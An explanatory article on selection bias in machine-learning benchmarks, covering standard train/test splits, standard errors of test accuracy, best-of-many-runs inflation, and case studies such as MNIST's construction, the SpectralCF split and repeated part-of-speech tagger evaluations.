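# Selection bias and the reuse of standard train and test splits in deep learning

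## Train and test splits, and three kinds of selection bias

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks, which are programs with many adjustable values, often millions. A training procedure sets these values by going through examples repeatedly. Most of the evidence on test scores comes from image classification, where an example is a picture with a label such as "frog" or "7", and the trained network, or model, has to find the right label for pictures that come without one. Research groups compare their models on shared datasets. Whoever publishes a dataset usually also publishes a division of it into training and test examples, called the standard split. Most later papers on the dataset use this split, and most papers on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, have done so for more than twenty years.

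When everyone uses the same split, results are comparable and nobody can pick a split that favours a new method. But a great many models are then tested on the same images. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, cites a count of more than 15,000 published papers with results on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with only 10,000 test images, and each of those papers also involved unpublished trial runs. Researchers tend to publish the models that scored well and drop the rest. The published scores may therefore suffer from selection bias, a systematic error caused by how somebody chose the split, the examples or the model to report.

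### Why the test examples must be new

High accuracy on the training examples doesn't show that a classifier will work on new ones. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, illustrates this with a program that stores every training image with its label. When the program receives an image, it looks for an exact match and returns the stored label. It is right every time on the training set, but on new photographs it finds no match and has to guess, so with ten equally common classes it is right one time in ten. Large neural networks are not lookup tables, but they can fit even randomly assigned labels, so they too have the capacity to memorise. We therefore can't tell from a perfect training score whether a network has learned what frogs look like or has memorised the training images.

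Researchers therefore keep some labelled examples out of training and score the finished model on those. They are the test set.

Before measuring the final test score, researchers have to choose hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training rather than learned from the data, such as the number of layers and the learning rate (how far each training step moves the network's values). They usually train several versions of the network and keep the best. They can't use the training score to pick the best version, because a network can score well by memorising the training data. If they use the test score, the test images have influenced the model and no longer count as new. The standard remedy, given in Fleuret's university course slides *Proper evaluation protocols*, is a separate validation set used only for tuning.

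The researcher trains every candidate on the training set, compares the candidates on the validation set, and scores only the winner on the test set, once. The winner's validation score is biased upward, because a candidate can win partly by luck on those particular images. Its test score does not have this bias, because the test images did not influence the choice. MLVU's *Model Evaluation*, from another university course, advises bluntly, "Save your test set until the very last minute."

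A lecture in the University of Washington's *CSE 599 Empirical Foundations of Machine Learning* (2021) contrasts this ideal with the workflow that the lecturers regard as typical, which has no validation set: download a dataset with its fixed split, download a model, train and tune it, and compute the test accuracy.

### What a test score estimates

Researchers use a test set to estimate a model's population accuracy, which is the accuracy it would have on unlimited new data from the same source. Labeling the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 is not useful in itself, because anyone can download their labels. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) defines the corresponding population loss as the probability that a model mislabels an example drawn from the underlying distribution. Because that distribution is usually unknown, researchers use the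 error on the test set as a proxy.

How close the proxy comes depends on the number of test images. Write p for the population accuracy and n for the number of images, and suppose that each image is an independent draw. An image counts as 1 if the model labels it correctly and 0 if not. A quantity that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has variance p(1 − p). The test accuracy is the average of n such quantities, and averaging divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the test accuracy and the population accuracy:

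standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The population accuracy p is unknown, so we substitute the test accuracy when computing the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model with 95% accuracy on 10,000 images, this gives √(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0022, which is about 0.22 percentage points, or 22 images. A test score falls within two standard errors of the population accuracy about 95% of the time, so a score of 95.0% is compatible with a population accuracy of roughly 94.6% to 95.4%. Recht and colleagues report this interval for a network that scored 95.0% on CIFAR-10.

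Halving the standard error takes four times as many test examples. MLVU advises using at least 500. At 95% accuracy, a test set of that size has a standard error of nearly one percentage point, which is small enough to tell a good model from a poor one but not to rank two good ones. The standard error is largest for a model that is right half the time. For that model, Dive into Deep Learning calculates that bringing two standard errors down to one point takes 10,000 examples, the size of many popular test sets, and that a guarantee that doesn't rely on the normal approximation takes about 15,000. The same chapter observes that thousands of papers a year make a big deal of improvements of one point or less, though it grants that a point is a lot when the error rate is already close to zero.

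The formula also depends on conditions that are easy to forget. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists what must hold for a test score to be an estimate of performance on new data: the test data are independent of the models, the examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, and there are enough of them. The standard error addresses only the number of examples. It measures random sampling error, which is about as likely to lower a score as to raise it. Choosing a model for its test score or taking test images from the wrong source doesn't make the standard error any larger, so it can't reveal either problem.

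### The standard splits of four datasets

Four image datasets recur in the research on split reuse. MNIST has greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 pixels square. CIFAR-10 has colour photographs, 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck, and CIFAR-100 has photographs of the same size in a hundred classes. ImageNet is far larger. Papers that use it nearly always use the 2012 competition version, which has full-size photographs in a thousand classes. The sizes below come from *The MNIST Database* (LeCun, Cortes and Burges), *The CIFAR-10 dataset* (Krizhevsky) and the ImageNet competition pages.

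| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 60,000 | none | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | none | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50,000 | none | 10,000 |
| ImageNet (2012) | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 50,000 | 100,000, labels withheld |

Accuracy on a single class is measured on a much smaller sample than accuracy on the whole test set. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images of each class, which its makers picked at random, and CIFAR-100 has 100. If a model correctly classifies 80% of the maple tree test images in CIFAR-100, the standard error of that figure is four percentage points.

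MNIST and the two CIFAR datasets come without a validation set, so a researcher who wants one has to take it from the training images. Tuning on the test images instead takes no extra work and leaves no trace in the published paper. MLVU tells students to state in their papers that they didn't use the test set to make their choices, because readers usually can't tell from the results.

ImageNet does have a validation set. Its organisers planned 150,000 photographs for validation and testing together, released a random 50,000 of them with labels, and withheld the labels of the rest. To get a test score, researchers must send predictions to an evaluation server, and the organisers ask for no more than two submissions a week. The validation set has no such limit, so most papers report accuracy on it, as Recht and colleagues note. Researchers also use it to develop architectures and tune hyperparameters,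 which means the same 50,000 images are used for both tuning and evaluation. At 95% accuracy, the standard error on these images would be about 0.1 points, half that of CIFAR-10, but it doesn't measure the effect of tuning.

### Three selections under one name

"Selection bias" can refer to three different problems. A researcher may choose a split because it favours their own method. The makers of a dataset may choose test examples that do not represent the data. Or a researcher may train many models and use their test scores to choose which one to report. These problems are often grouped together. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review, lists rankings that change with the split, splits that do not match the intended use, and overfitting through repeated use of a test set under the single heading of test-train splits. They need to be distinguished because using a fixed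 split affects each one differently.

Suppose a botanist has 5,000 labelled photographs of leaves and no standard split. She divides them at random into 4,000 for training and 1,000 for testing, trains her own network and an older one, and compares their scores. She does this for twenty different divisions. Her network wins nine times and loses eleven, and she publishes only the division on which it wins by the most, 1.8 points. Every number in her paper is correct, but readers cannot see the other nineteen results. A standard split would have prevented this, as long as she kept to it, because she would have had only one comparison to report. She could still have tried several datasets and reported only those that favoured her network, and Fleuret includes "data-set selection" in a list of ways to cheat.

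A split can also mislead when nobody is competing for a high score. Suppose the makers of a collection of bird photographs use those from January to October for training and those from November and December for testing. Many of the test photographs then show birds in snow. Most models score lower than they would on photographs from the whole year, and a model that handles white backgrounds well moves up the ranking. Keeping the same split for later papers makes their results comparable with one another, but those results all give a biased estimate of performance over the whole year.

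Some standard datasets have drawn their training and test data from different sources. The American standards institute NIST originally took its training digits from Census Bureau employees and its test digits from high-school students, which is why LeCun and colleagues mixed the two sources to make MNIST. ImageNet still has a milder mismatch. According to Recht and colleagues, its training images come from several search engines and its validation images almost entirely from Flickr, so a validation score estimates accuracy on Flickr photographs rather than on new images like those in the training set. Researchers sometimes create a mismatch on purpose, for instance by training on short sentences and testing on long ones. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues discuss this option as a harder test of language models in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020).

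The third kind of selection bias can arise with any test split, because it comes from reporting the best of several test scores. Suppose a student trains the same network thirty times on CIFAR-10, changing only the seed, the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the network's initial weights. Suppose also that every version has a population accuracy of exactly 95%. Their test scores will scatter around 95% with a standard error of 0.22 points, and if the versions make their mistakes independently of one another, the best score will be about 95.4%. If the student reports that score, the extra 0.4 points are inflation, the amount by which a reported test score exceeds population accuracy because of selection.

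Error rates vary in this way across actual training runs. Fleuret ran one MNIST experiment a hundred times with different random starting weights and got error rates from 0.82% to 1.3%, with a median of 1.0%. The best run beat the median by 0.18 points, nearly two standard errors at that level of accuracy. Part of that lead may be real, since different starting weights can produce networks of different quality, but one test set isn't enough to tell how much is real and how much is luck.

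Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, use "selection bias" for the error that results from choosing a model this way. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, uses the term "selection leakage" when held-out scores guide the choice of models, hyperparameters or seeds. Roth distinguishes this from "boundary leakage", a mismatch between how the data are split and the conditions in which the model will be used. Roth studied tabular data, not images, but the distinction fits the student and the snowy birds well enough. In Freiesleben and Zezulka's terms, the bird photographs break the condition that all examples come from one distribution, and the student breaks the condition that the test data are independent of the model.

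A fixed split does not prevent this last kind of selection, and public test labels make it easy. Scoring another version on MNIST or CIFAR-10 takes little time, and each attempt uses the same 10,000 test images. The selection can also happen across papers. If thirty groups train one network each, and other researchers cite and build on only the one with the highest score, that score is as inflated as the student's, even though none of the groups did anything wrong.

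## Why researchers keep the original split

A botanist who splits her own leaf photographs twenty ways can publish the most flattering split, because nobody fixed one before she began. CIFAR-10 comes with a standard split. The dataset's makers set aside its 10,000 test photographs years before anyone designed today's networks, so they can't have chosen the photographs to suit any of those networks. A researcher could still make a different split, but readers would notice and ask why.

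A shared split also means that every model is tested on the same examples, which makes comparisons less noisy. Suppose two groups each have a network with a population accuracy of 95%, and each draws its own random test set of 10,000 images. Each score has a standard error of 0.22 points, so the difference between them has a standard error of √(0.22² + 0.22²) ≈ 0.31 points. About one time in ten, one network will score at least half a point higher although the two are equally good. If both groups use the same test set and it happens to contain unusually many blurred photographs, both scores will fall, and part of the sampling error will cancel out when they are compared.

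Keeping the original split lets researchers compare a new model with old ones without running the old ones again. On the MNIST web page, LeCun and colleagues list nearly seventy results, from an error rate of 12.0% for a simple linear classifier in 1998 to 0.23% for a committee of 35 convolutional networks in 2012. Someone with a new method trains one model, measures its error on the same 10,000 test digits and compares it with the list. The comparison still needs some care because researchers prepare the images differently, and a column in the list shows these steps. Straightening slanted digits beforehand lowers the linear classifier's error from 12.0% to 8.4%.

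Rerunning old models is laborious, and researchers may put their rivals' models at a disadvantage, perhaps without meaning to. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, re-examined neural recommender systems, which suggest films, products or articles to users. The developers of one system, MCRec, had copied the settings of some rival models from an earlier paper instead of tuning them to the new data. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues properly configured a much simpler traditional method, it beat MCRec on every measure. Many of the scores on the MNIST list come from the people who built the models, who had a strong incentive to tune them well.

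Research on recommender systems has no generally accepted split, which makes results hard to compare. *Exploring Data Splitting Strategies for the Evaluation of Recommendation Models* (2020) compares several models under three ways of splitting the same data and finds that their ranking depends strongly on the split. *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (2026) surveys fifty papers that repeat earlier experiments and finds that 11 used random splits and 29 do not report what type of split they used, so readers of those 29 cannot allow for its effect.

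The situation is similar in research on making classifiers treat different groups of people more equally. Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, found that 232 of 324 experimental papers reported their split. The sizes varied, with 39 papers training on 80% of the data, 35 on 70% and 16 on 67%. Even when two papers use the same dataset, their scores may not be directly comparable if they split it differently.

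### Standard datasets as an answer to "threats to validity"

Software-engineering papers usually list "threats to validity", which are reasons the conclusions might be wrong, along with the precautions the researchers took. Internal threats are possible mistakes in the study itself, and external threats are reasons the results might not carry over to other data and models. Papers on testing deep-learning systems often cite standard datasets in these lists, but not all for the same reason.

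Ma, Papadakis and colleagues (2019) mention the split explicitly in *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems*. They compared ways of finding the images that a network is most likely to get wrong, using CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures with as many training and test images as MNIST. In discussing internal threats to validity, they say their networks reached high accuracy on datasets "used as is (including their splitting into training and test sets)", and they take this as a sign that their set-up was sound. This reasoning makes sense because other researchers have trained many similar networks on the same split, so a serious programming error would probably show up as an unusually low score. On a home-made split, an easy test set could hide the error. Under external threats, they add that established settings allow comparison with related work.

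Other papers justify only their choice of dataset. In *DeepMutation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018) deliberately damage networks to see whether a given set of test images exposes the damage. They acknowledge that their choice of datasets could be a threat to validity, but respond that MNIST and CIFAR-10 are widely studied. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (2025) adopts five widely used datasets and models from prior work because standardisation makes evaluation consistent.

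*Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025) mentions selection bias explicitly: "To reduce selection bias, we chose well-known datasets". This is a weaker precaution than keeping a standard split, since researchers can still choose among many well-known datasets. Ma, Papadakis and colleagues, for example, left out the original MNIST because networks could easily reach 100% validation accuracy on it. That is a good reason, and they state it openly, but readers have to rely on such statements to know why a dataset is missing.

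*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) uses the same training and test sets for a new method and its two rivals, since the comparison would otherwise be almost meaningless. The botanist took the same precaution, giving both networks the same training and test photographs in each of her twenty splits. She still misled her readers, because she chose among the splits afterwards.

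### How the makers of MNIST divided the digits

LeCun and colleagues, who made MNIST, rejected NIST's own split, which used Census Bureau employees' digits for training and high-school students' digits for testing. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) reports that there were 2,000 employees and 500 students. The employees' digits were much cleaner and easier to recognise, so training on the employees and testing on the students would make a method look worse than doing the reverse. LeCun and colleagues objected that the result of an experiment should be "independent of the choice of training set and test", so they made both of their own sets from equal parts of employees' and students' digits.

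The students' digits were in scrambled order, but NIST had recorded who wrote each one, so LeCun and colleagues sorted them by writer. They put the first 250 students' digits into the new training set and the other 250 students' digits into the new test set, which gave each set nearly 30,000 digits. They then filled both sets up to 60,000 with employees' digits, starting at image 0 for the training set and at image 35,000 for the test set. They released only 10,000 of the test digits, half written by students and half by employees.

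Sorting by writer let LeCun and colleagues keep the writers in the two sets apart. People tend to write a digit much the same way each time. The students had written about 117 digits each, so assigning single digits at random would have put practically every student in both sets. A network could then have gained accuracy by learning how a particular student writes a seven. Its test score would have estimated its accuracy on familiar handwriting, but a post office needs to know how well it reads postcodes written by strangers. The employees' digits were already in blocks by writer. According to Yadav and Bottou, the training set stops at image 30,949, which leaves a gap of about 4,000 images before the test digits begin.

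Yadav and Bottou traced the employees' half of the released MNIST test set to only 48 people, who contributed about a hundred digits each, so the digits are not the independent draws that the standard error formula requires. They think this matters little, because the employees' digits are so clean that they account for few of the errors. They also found that the students' digits are in the first half of the test set and the employees' in the second, the opposite of the order given on the MNIST web page. Anyone who tests on only the first 5,000 images to save time is therefore using the harder half.

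### A thousand splits of 200 tweets

Mixing the sources removed a systematic difference between the training and test digits, but chance still affects which examples end up in which set. With few examples, this can greatly change the result.

In 2019 Anastasopoulos and Whitford published a guide to machine learning for researchers in public administration. Their example used a model to recognise tweets in which American federal agencies presented themselves as moral, for instance as honest or compassionate. The model was a collection of decision trees, but the problem with the split would be the same for a neural network. Anastasopoulos and Whitford labelled 200 tweets by hand, drew 140 at random for training and tested the model on the other 60. They reported a precision of 86.7%, which means that about 87 of every 100 tweets the model marked as moral should really have been so.

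In *Small data problems in political research*, De Vos and Verberne (2021) first repeated the experiment exactly and got the same result. They then reran it with 1,000 random splits into 140 and 60 tweets, changing nothing else. Precision ranged from 30% to 100%, with a median of 69% and a standard deviation of 14 points. Only six of the splits gave a precision as high as the published one.

De Vos and Verberne attribute this spread to the model, which they call unstable because it changes so much with the training tweets. But the small test set may explain most of it. Of the 200 tweets, 82 were about moral reputation, so a test set of 60 contains about 25 of them. The model found 30% of these on average, which is seven or eight tweets. At a precision of 69%, it must have labeled about 11 tweets as being about moral reputation, so one more mistake lowers the precision by nine points. The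 standard error for a precision of 0.69 on 11 tweets is √(0.69 × 0.31 / 11) ≈ 0.14, the same as the spread that de Vos and Verberne measured.

The count of six is surprisingly low, because the published figure is about 1.3 standard deviations above the median, and if the results followed a bell curve, roughly 100 of the 1,000 splits would have done as well. The distribution may be skewed. Either way, Anastasopoulos and Whitford had a favourable split, and de Vos and Verberne are right to treat the average over all the splits as more realistic.

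There is no sign that Anastasopoulos and Whitford searched for this split. They used a single seed so that others could reproduce their work, and de Vos and Verberne easily did. But a reader of the original paper could not have known whether the split was a lucky draw or the best of many. Someone who searched these 1,000 splits could have reported a precision of 100%. The mistake also affected more than the score, because Anastasopoulos and Whitford used the model to label another 26,402 tweets and then compared the agencies using those labels.

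Redrawing the split of a dataset as large as CIFAR-10 can change which of two models with similar scores is ahead, but it could not raise a model's score by 20 or 30 points.

If someone else had chosen the 140 training tweets and 60 test tweets in advance, Anastasopoulos and Whitford might still have had a lucky split. But readers would have known that the two researchers had not looked for one, and later researchers could have tested other models on the same 60 tweets.

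### When the developers of a method supply the split

All this assumes that whoever fixed the split had no interest in how a particular method would do on it. The recommender system SpectralCF shows what can happen otherwise. Its developers tested it on three datasets, including MovieLens-1M, which contains about a million film ratings. *Spectral Collaborative Filtering* (2018) reports that they randomly selected 80% of each user's items for training, tested on the rest, and averaged the results of five such splits. Their main measure was recall, the proportion of a user's test items that appear among the system's top recommendations. On MovieLens-1M they reported a recall 16.1% higher than that of the strongest competing model.

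SpectralCF's developers published their code together with one training set and one test set for MovieLens-1M. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues ran the code on these files, SpectralCF's recall in the top 20 recommendations was 50% higher than that of their best comparison method. No split was available for the other two datasets, so they made their own by following the description in the SpectralCF paper. On both, SpectralCF did worse than every comparison method, including one that recommends the most popular items to everybody.

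This made them suspicious of the MovieLens files, so they compared each film's popularity in the training and test sets. In a random split the two should be close, but for many films they were far apart. They also calculated the Gini index, which is 0 if all films are equally popular and approaches 1 if a few films get nearly all the ratings. A random split gives about 0.79 for both sets. The supplied training set had a similar value, but the supplied test set had 0.92.

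Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues then made their own five random splits of MovieLens-1M and averaged the results across them. They retuned the settings so that SpectralCF would not suffer from settings meant for other data.

| Method | Recall, top 20 | Recall, top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular films for everybody | 0.185 | 0.424 |
| Best comparison method | 0.291 | 0.588 |
| SpectralCF | 0.184 | 0.425 |

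SpectralCF went from leading by 50% to trailing the best comparison method by 37% in the top 20, and it did about as well as the program that ignores users' tastes.

It remains unclear how the supplied split came about. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues asked the developers but received no explanation. Someone may have uploaded the wrong files. The Gini index is good evidence that the split was not random, but it doesn't fully explain SpectralCF's lead. SpectralCF also beat the popularity program, even though a test set dominated by a few popular films might be expected to help that program as well.

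The split that SpectralCF's developers published would have looked like any other standard split to anyone who downloaded it. Another group could have used it in good faith to compare its own recommender with SpectralCF, and would have found SpectralCF much stronger than it is. Even with no stake in SpectralCF, the group would have got a biased result, because people who did have a stake had made the split. However, others could discover the problem only because the developers had published their files. Developers who supply a split should therefore also describe exactly how they made it, and users should check that the files match the description.

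MNIST needs such a check too, since its makers competed on it. The list on their web page includes several versions of their own network, LeNet, with error rates between 0.7% and 1.7%. There is little cause for suspicion, however. According to Yadav and Bottou, the dataset was finished several months before the work on comparing methods began. The makers also assigned the digits by a simple published rule. When Yadav and Bottou applied this rule to the NIST collection to reconstruct the lost test digits, their training set had one more zero and one fewer eight than the original, and the same number of every other digit.

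Researchers who had no part in making MNIST and use its standard split cannot have chosen the test digits to suit their models. The test digits may still be unrepresentative. NIST also fixed its original split in advance and had no recognition method to promote, yet its test set contained harder handwriting than its training set.

A fixed split also doesn't limit what researchers do with the test scores. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues examined the code of NeuMF, another neural recommender whose developers had published their splits. The results were reproducible, but the developers had used the test set to choose how many passes the model made through the training data. Ma, Papadakis and colleagues, who were careful to leave the standard splits unchanged, may have done something similar. They kept the version of each network with the best "validation accuracy", but their description of the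 datasets mentions only training and test images, and elsewhere they use "validation accuracy" to mean accuracy on the test images.

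## What one fixed split hides

A researcher who never tunes on the test set still gets only one measurement from a standard split. When two models have similar accuracy, the one that scores higher on that split may score lower on another. The standard error covers only the effect of drawing other test images. A different split would also have changed the training images and so produced a different network.

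Most papers recommend a training method, not one particular trained network. Hocking, Thibault and colleagues (2024) warn in *SOAK* that a single split gives only one error figure for a method, which can be misleading. Researchers need to test the method on other splits to find out how much that figure depends on the split used.

### Six taggers on twenty new splits

Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, did this for part-of-speech taggers, programs that label each word of a sentence as a noun, verb and so on. Researchers usually test English taggers on Wall Street Journal articles from the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-labelled text. Since 2002 they have trained on sections 0 to 18, tuned on 19 to 21 and tested on 22 to 24. The test sections contain 129,654 words and punctuation marks.

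Gorman and Bedrick chose nine taggers from 2000 to 2018, each of which had the best published score when it appeared. Three would no longer compile or run. The other six, retrained on the standard split, scored between 96.46% and 97.74% and ranked in the published order. Gorman and Bedrick then compared every pair of taggers with McNemar's test, which uses only the words that one tagger got right and the other got wrong. If two taggers are equally good, each should get about half of these words right, and the test gives the probability of a result at least as lopsided as the observed one. The difference was significant for every pair.

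They then randomly split the sentences twenty times, each time using 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, and retrained all six taggers on each split. Because running twenty tests increases the chance of a false positive, they used the Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test. They also repeated the experiment on OntoNotes, which contains many of the same articles with new labels. The table shows how many of the twenty splits had the second tagger performing significantly better than the first.

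| Taggers compared | Penn Treebank | OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|
| TnT and Collins | 20 | 20 |
| Collins and LAPOS | 20 | 7 |
| LAPOS and Stanford | 1 | 0 |
| Stanford and NLP4J | 19 | 20 |
| NLP4J and Flair | 20 | 20 |

Most of the published ranking held on the twenty new splits, except for the Stanford tagger's lead over LAPOS. On the standard split of the Penn Treebank, that lead was 0.13 points, or about 170 words. It was statistically significant on the standard split but on only one of the new ones. LAPOS scored higher on two of the twenty new splits of the Penn Treebank and on fourteen of twenty for OntoNotes.

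Gorman and Bedrick suggest that the Stanford tagger is "overfit to the standard split". The Penn Treebank figures are weaker evidence for this than they look, because Stanford was level or ahead in 18 of the 20 splits. It may well be slightly better, by a margin too small to pass a strict test. The reversal on OntoNotes is stronger evidence, but the split chosen in 2002 could have favoured Stanford by chance, without anyone having fitted anything to the test set.

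The method of drawing the new splits may also have affected the results. Shuffling single sentences puts sentences from one article into both the training and the test set. On the standard split, the word "asbestos" appears fifteen times in one training article but only once in the whole test set. Random splits even out such differences, and the taggers scored slightly higher on them. Stanford's clearest advantage over LAPOS on the standard split was on words absent from the training set, of which it labelled 90.6% correctly against 88.7%. If shuffling left fewer of these words in the test set, that advantage added less to Stanford's overall accuracy. Stanford could then lose its lead on shuffled sentences even if it were the better tagger for new articles.

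Gorman and Bedrick advised adding tests on random splits to the usual evaluation when researchers want to establish that a new system is the best. They gave two reasons. When a whole field uses the same test set for years, researchers may unconsciously adapt their systems to its quirks. And because few papers are published without a new best score on the standard split, lucky results are more likely to be published, especially on a task where accuracy is already close to its ceiling.

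### New splits or new data

Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues replied in 2020 that random splits are flawed too, because they make a system look better than it will be on new text. For each of seven language tasks, they found a sample of text that users would expect the system to handle. For taggers trained on the Wall Street Journal, the sample was news from the Xinhua agency. For a program that predicts the emoji in a tweet, they trained on earlier tweets and used those from the last day in the collection as the sample.

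They compared the scores on these new samples with scores on several kinds of split. One kind used the longest tenth of the sentences as the test set. For another, which they call adversarial, they picked a sentence at random and used its nearest neighbours as the test set, so that the test sentences resembled one another and differed from the training sentences. The table shows results for four of the tasks. Each score is the percentage of a random guesser's errors that the system avoids, so a negative score means the system did worse than guessing.

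| Task | Standard split | Random | Longest sentences | Adversarial | New sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 96.1 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 94.4 | 92.7 |
| Detecting swapped words | 80.0 | 80.8 | 69.5 | 70.6 | 45.0 |
| News topics | none | 68.1 | 72.0 | 63.4 | 61.8 |
| Emoji prediction | none | 12.5 | 19.6 | −4.0 | 9.1 |

On all seven tasks, the random splits gave better results than the new samples. Søgaard and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several independent test sets and, where that is impossible, using deliberately harder splits. Results on the adversarial splits were on average the closest to those on the new samples, with a mean squared error of 0.011, compared with 0.030 for random splits, where a perfect task score is 1.

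Nearly all of that average's advantage comes from two tasks, detecting swapped words and identifying which word a sentence contains. On emoji prediction, the adversarial splits were further from the truth than the random ones, and they were still too optimistic on four of the seven tasks. This is expected, because the difficulty of an artificial split has no necessary connection to the difficulty of future text. A harder split helps find where a system fails, but its score does not reliably predict performance on new data.

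Søgaard and colleagues checked whether Xinhua news is simply a different kind of text, using a simple classifier based on common words. It told the Penn Treebank's validation sections from its test sections 64% of the time, and from the Xinhua sample 69% of the time, so by this measure the new text was only a little more distinct. They concede that different annotators might explain the taggers' drop, though not the drops on the other tasks.

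The two sides are estimating different things. Gorman and Bedrick want to know which of two taggers would do better on more text like that in the Penn Treebank. Random splits suit this question about population accuracy, except that sentences from one article can end up in both the training and test sets. Søgaard and colleagues want to know how well a tagger will do on the news it is given in actual use, and no split of old Wall Street Journal articles can measure that.

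Testing on random splits and testing on a new sample can even lead a researcher to opposite design choices. When Søgaard and colleagues removed their tagger's final layer, which chooses the labels of a sentence jointly, its score fell from 96.2 to 95.2 on random splits but rose from 92.7 to 93.0 on the new Xinhua sample.

Random redrawing also hides any difference between the standard training and test sets, because it mixes them. Hocking and colleagues designed their method to measure this difference. They cut both sets into several parts and hold out one part of, say, the test set. They then train one model on the rest of the test set, a second on the training set, and a third on both, and score all three on the held-out part. If the second model does as well as the first, the two sets contain similar patterns. This comparison can mislead when the training set is larger, as in CIFAR-10,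 which has five times as many training images as test images, because more data alone could make up for a mismatch. Hocking and colleagues applied the method to eleven datasets with published splits, including MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### How much of the variation comes from the data

A deep-learning result also depends on the initial weights, the order of the training examples and the hyperparameters the researcher happened to find. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of each separately on five tasks, including classifying CIFAR-10 images, marking objects in photographs and judging whether film reviews are positive.

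They varied one source at a time and trained 200 networks for each. To vary the data, they drew a training set at random with replacement, so that some examples appeared more than once and others not at all, and tested on examples they had not drawn. For hyperparameters, they ran each of three common search methods 20 times from scratch, with up to 200 trials per search.

The choice of data was the largest source of variation. Changing either the initial weights or the order of the training examples generally produced less than half as much variance. Repeating the hyperparameter search produced, on average, about as much variance as changing the initial weights. (A source with half the variance has about 70% of the standard deviation.) These contributions overlap, so their sum is not the total variance.

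On the three classification tasks, the spread from redrawing the data was close to what the standard error formula gives, so most of it seems to come from the limited number of test examples rather than from differences between training sets. Larger test sets should reduce this spread, but researchers also use them to argue over smaller differences. Bouthillier and colleagues found that the total variation was about as large as the typical improvement from one published record to the next. In simulations based on their measurements, comparing a single run of each method missed about 75% of the improvements worth detecting.

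Averaging several runs is the natural remedy, but how much it helps depends on what changes between them. In the ideal procedure, every run has its own split, seed and hyperparameter search. A hundred such runs took Bouthillier and colleagues 1,070 hours. Searching once and reusing the hyperparameters cut this to 21 hours. When they then changed only the initial weights, as most researchers do, the average of a hundred runs was at best as precise as the average of two ideal runs. Redrawing the data for each run made it as precise as two to ten ideal runs, depending on the task. Changing everything except the hyperparameters made it more precise still, in the same 21 hours.

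### Twenty runs on one split against twenty splits

*Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) explains why repeated runs on a fixed split achieve so little. The paper is about cross-validation, in which a researcher splits the data several times, trains and tests a new model on each split, and averages the scores.

They separate the error of a test score into two parts. The first part is shared by all runs on a split: if the test set happens to contain unusually hard examples, every network trained on that split will score too low. The second part is specific to a run, because two networks with different seeds get different test examples wrong. Write A₁ for the variance of the shared part and A₂ for the variance of the specific part. Averaging K runs on one split divides the specific part by K and leaves the shared part as it was:

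variance of the average = A₁ + A₂ / K

Now let ρ = A₁ / (A₁ + A₂), the proportion of the variance that the runs share. Dividing the variance of a single run, A₁ + A₂, by the variance of the average gives the gain from repeating:

gain = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

A gain of 2 means that the repeated runs are as precise as one run with a test set twice as large. The gain ranges from K, the number of runs, when the runs share nothing (ρ = 0), to 1 when they share everything (ρ = 1) and repetition adds no precision. For any ρ in between, the gain cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many runs there are.

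To test this, Eve and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets for a problem in which a model has to predict a number, with 100 training examples per split. On every dataset, they trained each method twenty times on one fixed split, changing only the seed, and once on each of twenty random splits, so both schemes used the same number of training runs. They then subtracted each model's score on a very large extra sample from its test score. This removed real differences in quality between the twenty models and left only the error due to the small test set.

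The methods included a small neural network; random features, which passes the inputs through randomly chosen functions before fitting a linear model; ridge regression, a linear method with no randomness; and ExtraTrees, which averages 200 randomised decision trees. The last column is the typical error with the frozen split divided by the typical error with twenty splits.

| Method | Specific to a run | Predicted gain, frozen split | Measured gain, frozen split | Error, frozen ÷ resampled |
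|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| ExtraTrees | 1% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Small neural network | 55% | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Random features | 65% | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

The formula predicts the measured gains well. For the neural network, ρ is 0.45, which limits the gain from repeated runs on the frozen split to about 2.2, and twenty runs had already reached 2.1. For random features, twenty frozen runs removed about 57% of the error variance, while twenty resampled splits removed about 89%, a gain of 9.3. For ridge regression, all twenty frozen runs were identical and so removed none of the variance, while resampling removed about three quarters.

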